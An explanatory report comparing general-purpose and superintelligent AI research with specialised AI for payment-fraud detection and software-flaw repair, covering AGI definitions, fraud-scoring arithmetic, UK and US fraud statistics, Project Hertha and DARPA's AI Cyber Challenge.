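# Building superintelligence or specialised AI for fraud detection and cyber defence

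## What counts as superintelligence and what counts as specialised security AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) research can aim at systems that outdo people at nearly all intellectual work, or at systems that do one protective job, such as stopping fraudulent card payments or repairing flaws in software. Both kinds of research need computing power. A government with a year of time on a large data centre could use it to train a general model more capable than any it has now, or to build better systems for catching payment fraud and defending computer networks. A private laboratory with its own machines has the same choice.

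The decision is hard to discuss because the word "AI" covers both options and much else. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reviews the military systems called AI, from logistics software to autonomous weapons, and concludes that an objection to one type does not always apply to another. It recommends naming the system instead of using the word "AI" in debate wherever possible. This advice also applies to claims of success. A health ministry can learn very little from a fall in card fraud about whether an AI system could secure its hospitals' networks.

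### Narrow AI, general-purpose models, AGI and ASI

Narrow AI is trained for one task or a small family of tasks and needs retraining to do anything else. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) gives the examples of image recognition, chess programs and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from broad data and can do many tasks, including some that nobody trained them for. Aguirre thinks it is misleading to call these language models narrow, as some people do, on the grounds that their basic training task is only to predict text. He argues that predicting text well across so many subjects takes many different abilities.

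Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual work. These definitions are workable, but neither term has an agreed definition.

Definitions of AGI differ mostly in how much ability they require. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets the threshold at the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores machines from 0 to 100% on adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give people. The models of 2025 did not meet that standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains that the definition requires parity across the whole range of abilities, while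 those models scored highly on knowledge but had serious gaps elsewhere, including in long-term memory. Aguirre's "full" AGI must match or exceed top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no living person does. A machine could therefore meet Genewein's definition of AGI but fall far short of Aguirre's.

In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) compare several companies' definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while Google defines it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Leaked documents also described an arrangement between OpenAI and Microsoft under which AGI would count as achieved once OpenAI's technology had generated $100 billion in profits. Fletcher and Khan regard such definitions as political instruments, and the profit test supports their view, since higher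 sales could make a system count as AGI without any change to its code.

A deeper objection is that the category is confused. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it cannot be a test of generality. It proposes judging systems by how fast they adapt to new tasks. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, keeps the human comparison but proposes making it separately for ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Systems would be compared with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This would produce a profile across the faculties instead of a single verdict, which is probably more useful to anyone choosing what to build.

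For ASI the disagreement is smaller. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of 2014, which requires an intellect to exceed human performance greatly in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues want more. Their ASI would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and would do it in perhaps a tenth of the time. (The date is there for a reason: with later technology the experts might build an ASI and have it do the work.)

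Genewein and colleagues base their definition on a formal measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle pose, with more weight on the simpler ones. A chess engine scores points on only a small fraction of those tasks, however well it plays. Nobody can run this test in full, and Genewein and colleagues use it as a guide to what "general" means. It explains why they treat AGI and ASI as ranges on one continuum with no sharp border.

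As of autumn 2026, Genewein and colleagues judge current models superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to be AGI. Their examples include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, writing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and moving a 500,000-line codebase into another programming language in under two weeks. Frontier models have also found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Such work is still expensive, and OpenAI itself reported the Linux figure.

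### Three axes

It helps to ask three smaller questions about a system instead of whether it is "an AGI". Aguirre sorts systems by generality (how wide a range of tasks they handle), intelligence (how well they do those tasks, which this report calls capability) and autonomy (how far they act without human direction). He takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", and sees the greatest danger in systems where all three are high.

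An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, and it differs from a chatbot in its autonomy. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven published definitions of "agent" and sets out a six-level scale of autonomy. At the lowest level, the system can act only as its human principal dictates. At the next, it performs a single automated task and people directly oversee everything else. At the highest, it does everything without oversight, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think is undesirable unless its powers are tightly limited and its behaviour reliably matches what people want.

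Five systems show how the axes come apart.

| System | Generality | Capability | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card-fraud scorer | Very low: it rates payments | High on that one judgement, nil elsewhere | Low if an analyst reads the score, higher if the score blocks the payment |
| Chess engine | Very low: it plays chess | Superhuman | Low: it picks moves within a game that someone else sets up |
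| Chatbot | High | Uneven, up to expert level in some subjects | Low: it answers and the user acts |
| Vulnerability-finding agent | High in the underlying model, low in the job it is allowed to do | Expert on some software | Medium to high: it plans and runs its own tests |
| ASI | Nearly complete | Beyond large groups of experts | Disputed |

The fraud scorer's place on the last axis depends on how the bank uses it as much as on the software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish a financial adviser program that recommends trades from one that executes trades worth millions, though the calculations inside might be identical. In the same way, a fraud score that an analyst reviews before the bank acts differs from one that triggers the decline of a customer's card at the till.

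OpenAI's and Aguirre's definitions of AGI include autonomy, while Google's definition and the well-educated-adult standard leave it out. Genewein and colleagues define ASI by performance alone, so a machine that only answered questions would seem to qualify if it answered them better than any research institute. Such a machine might not stay passive. Aguirre suspects that a large increase on one axis tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to turn into an agent.

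Tool AI is AI meant to stay under its users' control and not pursue goals on its own. In Aguirre's scheme, it can be high on one or two axes but not on all three, and he wants developers to build it instead of AGI. A system that is low on two axes can still be dangerous. Aguirre would regulate an expert virology system more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive, because of the knowledge it contains.

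*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another dispute, over how to classify generality. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, classes systems as either narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to this binary and use five grades. The graded version suits security work better because a system that reviews code in a dozen programming languages is much more general than a chess engine but much less general than a chatbot, so it fits neither of the two categories well.

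### Superhuman in one domain

An AI system can be highly capable without being general, as chess programs have long shown. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero later reached superhuman play at chess, Go and shogi, which makes it somewhat broader than Deep Blue, as Erler and Müller remark, but still useless for anything except board games. They follow Bostrom in calling such programs "domain-specific" superintelligences, an unfortunate phrase because these systems are not ASI under anyone's definition. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) separates the two categories in its version of the "Levels of AGI" table, which lists AlphaZero, AlphaFold and the chess engine Stockfish as superhuman narrow AI and marks ASI as not yet achieved. Fletcher and Khan add the more ordinary example of Google's search engine, which nobody calls an AGI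 even though it has long been better than any single person at recalling facts.

Narrow systems can also need far less computation than general ones. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold used about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2023. If fraud detection and cyber defence were like protein folding, the government with the data centre could have superhuman protection for a tiny fraction of its budget and would hardly face a choice.

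Aguirre argues that for nearly any discrete, well-defined task, developers can construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it. It is not obvious that security tasks are discrete and well defined. Security lacks the fixed rules and unambiguous result of chess, and its opponents change their methods once a defence works. Aguirre illustrates the difficulty with self-driving cars. Driving looks like a narrow task, and fairly small systems manage it tolerably well, but the reliability that safety demands seems to take extensive knowledge of the world. Some security jobs may also look narrower than they are.

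### Specialised models and specialised applications

"Specialised security AI" covers both specialised models and specialised applications. Developers train a specialised model for a single domain, so its limits come from what it has learned. A network that has seen only card transactions, and outputs only a probability of fraud, cannot write a phishing email even if someone steals it. A specialised application is a general-purpose model that its operator confines to one job through instructions (look for memory errors in this program), tools (a compiler, a test machine) and permissions (read this code, touch nothing else). These limits are external to the model, which retains everything else it learned.

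Much current AI for cyber defence is of this latter sort because the work requires the skills of a good programmer. To repair a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can use, somebody has to read code written for an unrelated purpose, guess where its programmers went wrong, test the guess, and write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything. Frontier models have acquired these skills along with the rest of their training. The Linux patches came from the same class of general model as the mathematical manuscripts. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the new generation of agents typically consists of a powerful general model plus added software for reasoning, memory and tool use, and the profile of one underlying model "may vary hugely" with its tools and surroundings.

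Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its instructions and tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and because a bare model's results would not predict how the product behaves. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on the instructions and tools around it. A buyer of security software can accept this, but it matters more to someone deciding what research to fund, who would want to know whether a better result came from a better model or from better tools.

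The distinction also affects risk. Aguirre observes that a narrow system may surprise people with its results (a chess program finds moves no human would) but rarely with its scope, since it still only plays chess. A general-purpose model can also surprise people with its scope and the kinds of behaviour it shows. An operator who restricts such a model to defence is relying on the restrictions to hold.

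The distinction is less clear in real systems. Developers can train a general model and then train it further on security data. Aguirre imagines spending half of a fixed computing budget on general training and half on a narrower range of skills, which might produce superhuman ability in that range alongside near-human general intelligence. Companies also "distil" small specialised models from large general ones to reduce running costs. A model made this way is specialised when it runs, but part of its skill comes from the earlier general research, so an honest account of its costs would include some of the cost of that research.

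### What the choice turns on

To compare the two programmes, the government with a year of computing time first needs to know how much fraud a better detector would prevent, how many security flaws a better defender would repair, and what a more capable general model would do for science, the economy and security. It also needs to know the risks of each, from honest customers whose cards stop working to machines that nobody can control.

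Stopping work on general models would eventually hold back defenders if the best defensive tools are applications of frontier models, but not if specialised models suffice. Finally, the two programmes compete only to the extent that resources moved from one would help the other. A fraud team that is short of bank transaction records but has all the chips it can use would gain almost nothing from a year's use of a data centre.

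## How fraud detection works and what it prevents

A fraud detector estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent, and the bank then decides what to do with the payment. Most detectors are specialised models, although some payment companies now train large foundation models on their transaction records. Detection is difficult because fraud is rare, banks often learn late which payments were fraudulent, and criminals adapt.

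### One payment through the detector

Suppose somebody uses a card to buy a £400 phone from an online shop at three in the morning. The bank that issued the card receives the amount, the time, the name and type of the shop, and usually some details of the buyer's device. It adds its own records on the account, such as the customer's past purchases and any recent change of address.

Few of these facts mean much alone, so software combines them into features, which are numbers that put the payment in context. One feature might be the amount divided by the customer's average purchase. Others count the payments on the card in the past hour, or record whether the device has appeared on the account before. A £400 purchase is ordinary by itself, but it looks more suspicious if it is eight times the customer's average, comes from a new device and follows two £1 purchases within ten minutes. Thieves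 often test a stolen card number with small payments like these.

A model then turns the features into a score. Many detectors use a large set of decision trees, each of which applies a short series of yes-or-no tests and moves the score up or down a little. Each new tree corrects errors left by earlier trees. Developers also have to calibrate the score so that, for example, about one in five payments scoring 0.2 is fraudulent. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated because developers tend to train on samples with far more fraud than real traffic contains. They do this because a sample with the real proportions would consist almost entirely of honest payments.

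The bank compares the calibrated score with thresholds it set in advance. It lets the payment through if the score is below the lowest threshold. If the score is higher, the bank may challenge the customer, for instance by texting a one-time passcode, and it blocks the payment if the score passes a higher threshold. It can also send the case to an analyst. Human review suits large bank transfers better than card purchases, because a shopper will not wait an hour at the checkout.

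To retrain the model, the bank needs labels that record which payments were fraudulent. If the customer disputes the phone purchase three weeks later, the bank labels it as fraud. If nobody complains, the bank assumes the purchase was honest, which is sometimes wrong because people overlook small charges. When the bank blocks a payment, it never finds out whether it stopped a thief or an honest shopper unless the customer gets in touch, so it has the fewest reliable labels for the payments it considers most suspicious. It can fill this gap by letting a small random sample of these payments through and accepting the losses.

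For some scams the delay is much longer than three weeks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, notes that people can take years to realise that an investment or a romance was a fraud. A bank that retrains its model every month must therefore choose between recent payments with incomplete labels and older payments that have better labels but reflect outdated criminal methods.

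### Why most alarms are false

Imagine a detector that checks 1,000,000 payments, of which 0.1% are fraudulent. It catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 alarms are right, or about 8%. The detector makes few mistakes on any given honest payment, but there are 999 honest payments for every fraud. If r is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the share of frauds caught and f the share of honest payments flagged, then

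share of alarms that are right = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

Catching more fraud therefore hardly raises the share of alarms that are right. Even if the detector caught every fraud, only 9% of its alarms would be right. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged 0.1% of honest payments instead of 1%, about 47% of its alarms would be right. The assumed fraud rate of 0.1% is not pessimistic, since UK Finance puts losses on British cards in 2025 at 5.7p for every £100 spent, or 0.057% by value.

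The detector is still useful despite the 8% figure, because a flagged payment is about 80 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. Flags help analysts choose which payments to check, but they are much weaker grounds for refusing somebody's card.

### When a bank should block

Whether to block depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, L the loss from a missed fraud and C the cost of blocking an honest customer. If the bank allows the payment, it expects to lose pL. If it blocks the payment, the expected cost is (1 − p)C, because blocking does harm only when the customer is honest. Blocking is cheaper when

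pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + L).

Suppose C is £10, to cover a helpline call and the chance that the customer switches to another card. For the £400 phone, the threshold is 10/410, so the bank should block the payment if the probability of fraud is above 2.4%. The threshold is 33% for a £20 purchase and 0.2% for a £5,000 transfer. A single cut-off for all payments would therefore be a poor policy, even with a perfectly calibrated model.

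In the example of a million payments, suppose that each missed fraud costs £132, the average loss in 2025 from British remote-purchase fraud, in which criminals use stolen card details to buy things online, by phone or by post. Blocking every flagged payment saves £118,800 and costs £99,900 in trouble to honest customers. The gain is small and disappears if C is more than about £12. The bank would do better to apply the rule to each payment separately, since some flagged payments have a 60% chance of being fraudulent and others a 1% chance.

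Challenging a payment is cheap but stops only some fraud. Let K be the cost of challenging an honest customer and s the share of frauds that the challenge stops. Challenging beats allowing when p > K / (K + sL), and it beats blocking when p < (C − K) / (C − K + (1 − s)L). If K is 50p, s is 80%, C is £10 and L is £132, the bank should challenge payments whose probability of fraud is between about 0.5% and 26%, and block those above that range. If criminals learn to get round the challenge and s falls to 40%, the bank should block from about 11%. It then blocks more honest customers' payments, even though the model is as accurate as before.

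The formula's result also depends on whose costs it includes. A bank that does not have to refund a victim has a smaller L than the victim does, so it has a reason to let suspicious payments through. Since October 2024, British rules have made refunds mandatory for many scams in which the victim sends the money, up to £85,000 a claim. This brings the bank's L closer to the real loss. No similar rule corrects C. When a blocked payment leads to missed rent or embarrassment at the till, it harms the customer more than the bank, so a bank that counts only its own losses will block too many payments.

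### When the victim makes the payment

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into sending the money. In unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, someone else makes the payment without the account holder's consent.

A detector for stolen cards looks mostly for signs that the person paying is not the customer. These signs are missing in APP fraud, because the customer uses their own phone, enters the right password and passes every identity check. They may also ignore the bank's warnings, because they trust the criminal. The evidence of the fraud is in a conversation on a social network or over the phone, which the bank cannot see. UK Finance reports that 66% of APP cases in 2025 began online and 17% through telecommunications, based on what victims told their banks.

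Some APP fraud is easier to stop because banks can check whether the name on the account matches the name the customer typed. In an invoice scam, for instance, a house buyer who means to pay a solicitor receives a criminal's account details, and the mismatched name reveals the scam. Scams that redirect payments this way fell from over half of British APP losses in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. The name check does not help when the customer means to pay the account but has been deceived about the reason. Losses from purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams, which work like this, rose 35% in 2025 to £437 million.

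These scams often begin with small payments, so the later, larger ones look like part of a habit. The average romance scam in 2025 involved 9.7 payments. Each might look like a gift to a new partner, because the customer thinks it is one.

Banks can also look for evidence outside their transaction records. In a British scheme called Scams Signal, mobile networks send banks information in real time, which could reveal, for example, that a customer is on the phone while making a transfer. Bank staff can notice other signs of fraud themselves. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering work came back to their branch for another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men. According to UK Finance, the national scheme under which staff make such calls prevented £58.8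 million of losses in 2025.

The account that receives the money is another source of evidence. Criminals move stolen money through chains of accounts at different banks, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain.

### Project Hertha

*Project Hertha* tested whether the operator of a payment system, which sees transfers between all the banks, could help them find these chains. The Bank of England ran the project with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. Neither sells fraud software, so their result is more independent than most. The experiment covered money-laundering networks, through which the proceeds of fraud often pass, and did not test the detection of card fraud.

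No existing set of real data covered a whole payment system and marked the criminal accounts, so the project built an artificial one. An AI model trained on anonymised bank records generated 308 million transactions, covering a year of activity in 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. The team then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, designed with expert advice. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal. The banks had all the data on their own customers, while the payment system had only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and coded identifiers for the two accounts.

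The team trained the models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months and tested them on the last three months. It kept three other types out of the training data to imitate new criminal methods. Every model had to flag the riskiest 1% of accounts.

| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of scheme | 52% | 48% | 57% |
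| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

The project found that banks identified 12% more criminal accounts when they collaborated, and 26% more for new schemes. These are relative gains. The share of criminal accounts the banks found rose from 44% to 49%, which the BIS Innovation Hub itself calls a material but small improvement. The benefit was greatest for schemes spread over many accounts at many banks. Banks that fed the scores into their own models and learned when to rely on them also did better than those that simply combined the two sets of scores.

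Labels made a much bigger difference than collaboration. Using the payment system's data, models trained on confirmed past cases found 39% of the criminal accounts, while a model that looked for unusual patterns without labels found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the alarms from the model without labels were false, since most unusual behaviour is honest. The models trained with labels did better even on types of scheme they had never seen (31% against 5%). A fraud team with poor records of past cases would probably gain more from better records than from a more advanced model.

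A more advanced model did help, mainly with new types of scheme. The team compared XGBoost, a common decision-tree program, with a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. It used average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model ranks criminal accounts above honest ones. When banks and the payment system worked together, the transformer scored 0.53 overall against XGBoost's 0.50, and 0.24 against 0.15 on new types of scheme. The second gain is large in relative terms, but 0.24 is still a low score.

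Hertha also shows that the share of false alarms depends heavily on the threshold for flagging accounts. When the payment system flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of its alarms were false, but this rose to 73% when it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the criminals.

The experiment's main weakness is that its criminals were artificial. Experts designed the schemes, so a model could score well by recognising the experts' idea of money laundering. The simulated criminals also could not find out which accounts the system had flagged and change their methods in response. The experiment gives a fair comparison of different ways to use the same data, but it cannot show how much crime a real system would stop.

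### Losses and prevention in Britain and the United States

Criminals stole £1.28 billion from British banks and their customers through payment fraud in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, in just over four million cases. According to UK Finance, banks also prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud, or 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal this way. The prevention figure doesn't include authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

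The prevention figure comes from the banks and is hard to interpret. If a thief tries one stolen card at four shops, a bank might count four prevented losses, even if the card's limit would have allowed only one. The figure also combines the effect of AI with that of passcodes, simple rules and human checks. The ratio of fraud to spending is a better guide to progress. Card fraud fell by about a third, from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025, though chip cards and stronger identity checks must account for some of the drop.

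The latest figures cover the first half of 2026. Losses rose 8% on the year to £659.5 million, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026), a trade-press summary of the association's half-year report. Unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million while APP losses rose 22% to £316 million, so the two are now nearly equal. Banks reported preventing £810.5 million of unauthorised fraud, again about 70% of what criminals attempted.

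*UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that organisations filed over 220,000 cases with the National Fraud Database between January and June, a record for the first half of a year, mainly because of identity fraud and account takeovers. UK Finance meanwhile recorded 17% fewer unauthorised cases, but it counts only payment fraud that led to a loss, so both trends can be real.

American losses are larger and have risen faster. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers losses that the public reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. These totalled $20.9 billion in 2025, up 26%, of which $17.7 billion was fraud. Investment fraud cost $8.6 billion, against $283 million for credit-card and cheque fraud. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since people usually report a strange card charge to their bank and not the FBI. Still, the largest American losses are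 from the kinds of fraud that are hardest to identify with payment detectors.

In October 2024 the US Treasury announced that it had prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraudulent and improper payments in fiscal year 2024, up from $652.7 million the year before. It attributed about $1 billion of this to machine learning that identified fraudulent Treasury cheques faster. The rest came from changes such as wider screening of payments and closer attention to the riskiest ones. The sixfold rise therefore does not measure what AI achieved, and the Treasury was reporting on its own programme.

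Companies that sell fraud detection make bolder claims. Two of them, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, state in a foreword to UK Finance's annual report that prevented losses are outpacing criminal gains. This is true of unauthorised fraud, but the prevention total leaves out APP fraud, where losses rose 19% in 2025. BioCatch also reports a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British banks, based on data from its own product. The figure could be correct, but outsiders cannot easily check it. Official documents also use vendors' figures. Project Hertha's estimate of $3 trillion of illicit money a year comes from Nasdaq Verafin.

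### How criminals adapt

One-time passcodes made stolen card details less useful, so criminals began to trick customers into reading out the codes. They use a code to make a single purchase or, better for them, to register the victim's card in a digital wallet on their own phone. In the blocking rule, this means that a challenge now stops a smaller share of fraud. UK Finance credits the codes with reducing the average loss per case, which for remote purchases fell from £300 to £132 in about a decade. But the number of cases more than doubled between 2016 and 2025, so total losses from this kind of fraud barely changed.

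Sometimes the fraud moves elsewhere. The chips in British cards are hard to copy, so criminals copy the magnetic stripe and use the counterfeit card in countries that still accept stripes. Losses from counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025 as more countries changed their hardware to adopt chips.

Fraud may also have moved from stolen cards to scams. UK Finance argues that better detection is making traditional fraud harder and pushing criminals towards manipulating their victims. In 2025 unauthorised losses fell by £41 million and APP losses rose by £92 million, which is consistent with this argument but does not prove it. The people who run investment scams may never have stolen a card, and many of the scams counted in 2025 started earlier. Which? (2026), a British consumer group, points to a sharp rise in scams that use international transfers or transfers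 within a single bank, which the mandatory refund rules do not cover. Criminals might be choosing those routes because banks guard them less, but the figures would look the same if they had other reasons.

If blocked criminals often move to other targets, the value of the fraud a detector stops is larger than its benefit to society. Suppose a bank prevents £10 million of fraud, and the criminals then steal £4 million from customers of a smaller bank with weaker defences. The first bank can report £10 million of prevented fraud, but total losses fall by only £6 million. Shared defences reduce this problem because they leave fewer weak targets.

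### Scams that use AI

The FBI counted AI-related crime separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about 4% of all reported losses. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams, which are expensive with or without AI, made up $632 million of the total, so the higher average does not show that AI doubled the losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the bureau's warning that its figures may be too low, and victims of a well-made fake may never realise that AI was involved.

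KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) describes how scammers use AI to make fake social-media profiles, identity documents, videos and voice clones. To clone someone's voice, a criminal needs only a recording of them, which is often available on social media. The criminal then phones a parent in the voice of their son or daughter, invents an accident and asks for money. The parent makes the transfer from their own account, so this is another APP scam in which the bank sees nothing unusual about the payer. Attacks by AI agents on banks' own systems are a separate threat.

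Cloned voices could also fool banks that identify telephone customers by voice. There was no sign of this on a large scale in Britain in 2025, when losses from telephone-banking fraud fell 53% to £7.9 million, the lowest on record. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to voice-recognition software and partly to the decline of telephone banking.

Evidence on how much AI has added to British scams is thin. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses as fraud ‘remains one of biggest threats’* (2026) quotes a Barclays survey in which 78% of adults believed AI had made scams more convincing. They may well be right, but the survey measured opinion. Which? also blames AI for part of the rise in APP fraud, but the statistics it was responding to classify scams by type, payment method and origin, not by whether AI was used.

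### What honest customers pay

There is much less data on the harm to honest customers than on fraud. A bank knows how much money it refunded, but not how many people gave up on a purchase after it declined their card. This harm matters mainly because of its scale. At the rates in the million-payment example, blocking every flagged payment would turn away eleven honest customers for each fraud it stopped. Project Hertha cites reports that up to 95% of the alerts from many banks' systems for detecting money laundering are false.

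The errors affect some people more than others, because detectors look for unusual behaviour and some honest people behave unusually for most of their lives. The warning signs that Hertha built into its laundering schemes include new accounts, large cash deposits, round amounts and frequent payments to countries considered risky. A recently arrived waiter who banks his tips and sends £200 a month to his mother abroad could match all four.

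Closing an account does more harm than declining a card, because the customer may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. The blocking rule still applies, with a larger C. If a wrongful closure costs the customer £2,000 and leaving a criminal's account open costs £5,000, the bank should close the account only when the probability of crime exceeds 29%. Hertha's banks, working alone, would have been wrong about roughly 56% of the accounts they flagged, so the project passes its flags to investigators, who make the decision. Banks also have to avoid tipping off suspects, so an honest customer may never learn why the account was closed, which makes the closure hard to challenge.

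Better detection usually needs more data about everybody, since a bank cannot know in advance who the criminals are. Behavioural systems monitor how people use their banking apps as well as what they buy. Sharing data between banks, phone companies and social networks would help them find scams that none of them could detect alone, but it would also give more organisations a record of people's private lives.

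Hertha offers some evidence that the extra surveillance can be limited. Its payment system found nearly as many criminal accounts as the banks did, without using names, addresses or account histories from the banks. But real payment operators often hold names and addresses, and the project did not examine the legal questions that a working system would raise. Coded identifiers also give limited protection, since a year of someone's payments can reveal their employer, doctor and church.

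## How AI finds and repairs software flaws and detects intrusions

Cyber defence includes both repairing the flaws through which an attacker could get into a computer and detecting attackers who get in anyway. Detecting intruders resembles fraud detection, because software scores a stream of events and people investigate the suspicious ones. Repair takes longer. A bank can stop a bad payment within a second of scoring it, but finding a flaw in a program protects nobody until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix.

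### From a suspected flaw to an installed patch

Suppose a program for opening image files crashes on certain damaged pictures because of a memory error that an attacker could exploit. The program is open-source, meaning anyone can read and reuse its code, and hundreds of other products contain a copy.

The first step is to suspect that a flaw exists. An older automatic method is fuzzing, in which one program feeds another huge numbers of damaged inputs and records the crashes. Language models work more like human reviewers, reading the code and testing guesses about its mistakes. AI now does most of this step, but it works better when people tell it what matters. The Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many widely used open-source projects, describes in *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) how it scanned 230 code repositories in three days with Anthropic's model Claude Mythos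 5. Beforehand, 75 project committees wrote down what their software trusts and what it leaves to whoever runs it. Scans that used these descriptions cost about a fifth less because the model did less work rediscovering deliberate design choices.

The next step is to confirm that the flaw is real. AI can often do this by producing an input that makes the program fail. It is less reliable at judging whether the failure matters, because that depends on how people use the software. For example, a crash that only the machine's own administrator could cause is a bug but hardly a security risk. Human reviewers still make most of these judgements, and careless use of AI has given them more work. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a small data-transfer program used in much internet software. He estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports curl received in 2025 were legitimate. According to Axios'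 *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), he stopped paying rewards for reported flaws to discourage automated reports.

After a flaw is found, a language model can write a patch and test it. It reruns the input that caused the crash, then runs the project's existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything else. The second check matters because a patch can stop a crash by disabling the feature. Tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to test, so a person usually reads the patch as well.

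That person is normally a maintainer, one of the people who decide what goes into the program and will have to look after the new code for years. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon's cloud business, considers this the tricky step. He told Higgins in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs* that open source has always depended on relationships of trust. AI can write the report and the patch, but it cannot make a maintainer trust the stranger who sends them.

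Finally, the maintainers publish a new version, the makers of those hundreds of other products adopt it, and users install the result. SRLabs (2026), a security research firm, argues that a finding reduces risk only after all these steps are complete. Phones and browsers often update themselves, but somebody usually has to test the new version and schedule the installation for a hospital scanner or a bank's payment system.

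### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best-controlled test of the early steps is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the contest, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real software projects written in C and Java. The organisers planted flaws, so they knew how many there were to find.

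DARPA (2024) reported that the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15 in the August 2024 semifinal. They did much better in the final a year later. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that seven teams' systems searched 54 million lines of code containing 70 planted flaws, found 54 of them (77%) and patched 43 (61%), at an average of 45 minutes per patch. DARPA has also published figures of 86% and 68%, which fit a total of 63, the number of challenges given in ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*. With either total, the systems patched about four in five of the planted flaws they found.

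They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, 12 in Java projects and 6 in C projects. They patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones. Six cases are too few to prove that C is harder for such systems, but a real gap would matter because much old and important software is written in C.

DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task and compares this with the rewards that companies pay people for reporting flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison understates the systems' cost per flaw, because demonstrating a flaw and patching it counted as separate successes, and several teams could succeed with the same flaw. Computing and language models cost $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 different flaws that the systems patched (43 planted and 11 real). That is more than 40 times DARPA's figure. It may still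 be cheap for a repaired flaw in important software, but it excludes the teams' labour and the $29.5 million in prizes.

The contest's results are more trustworthy than most because the organisers checked them against known answers. But no maintainer had to accept the patches for the planted flaws, and no user had to install them.

### Big Sleep and CodeMender

Google uses separate systems to find software flaws and to repair them. Big Sleep, which Google DeepMind built with the company's Project Zero security team, finds the flaws. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that it found twenty previously unknown flaws in widely used programs. Google at first kept the details confidential, but said it would list the flaws on a public tracker where developers could verify and fix them.

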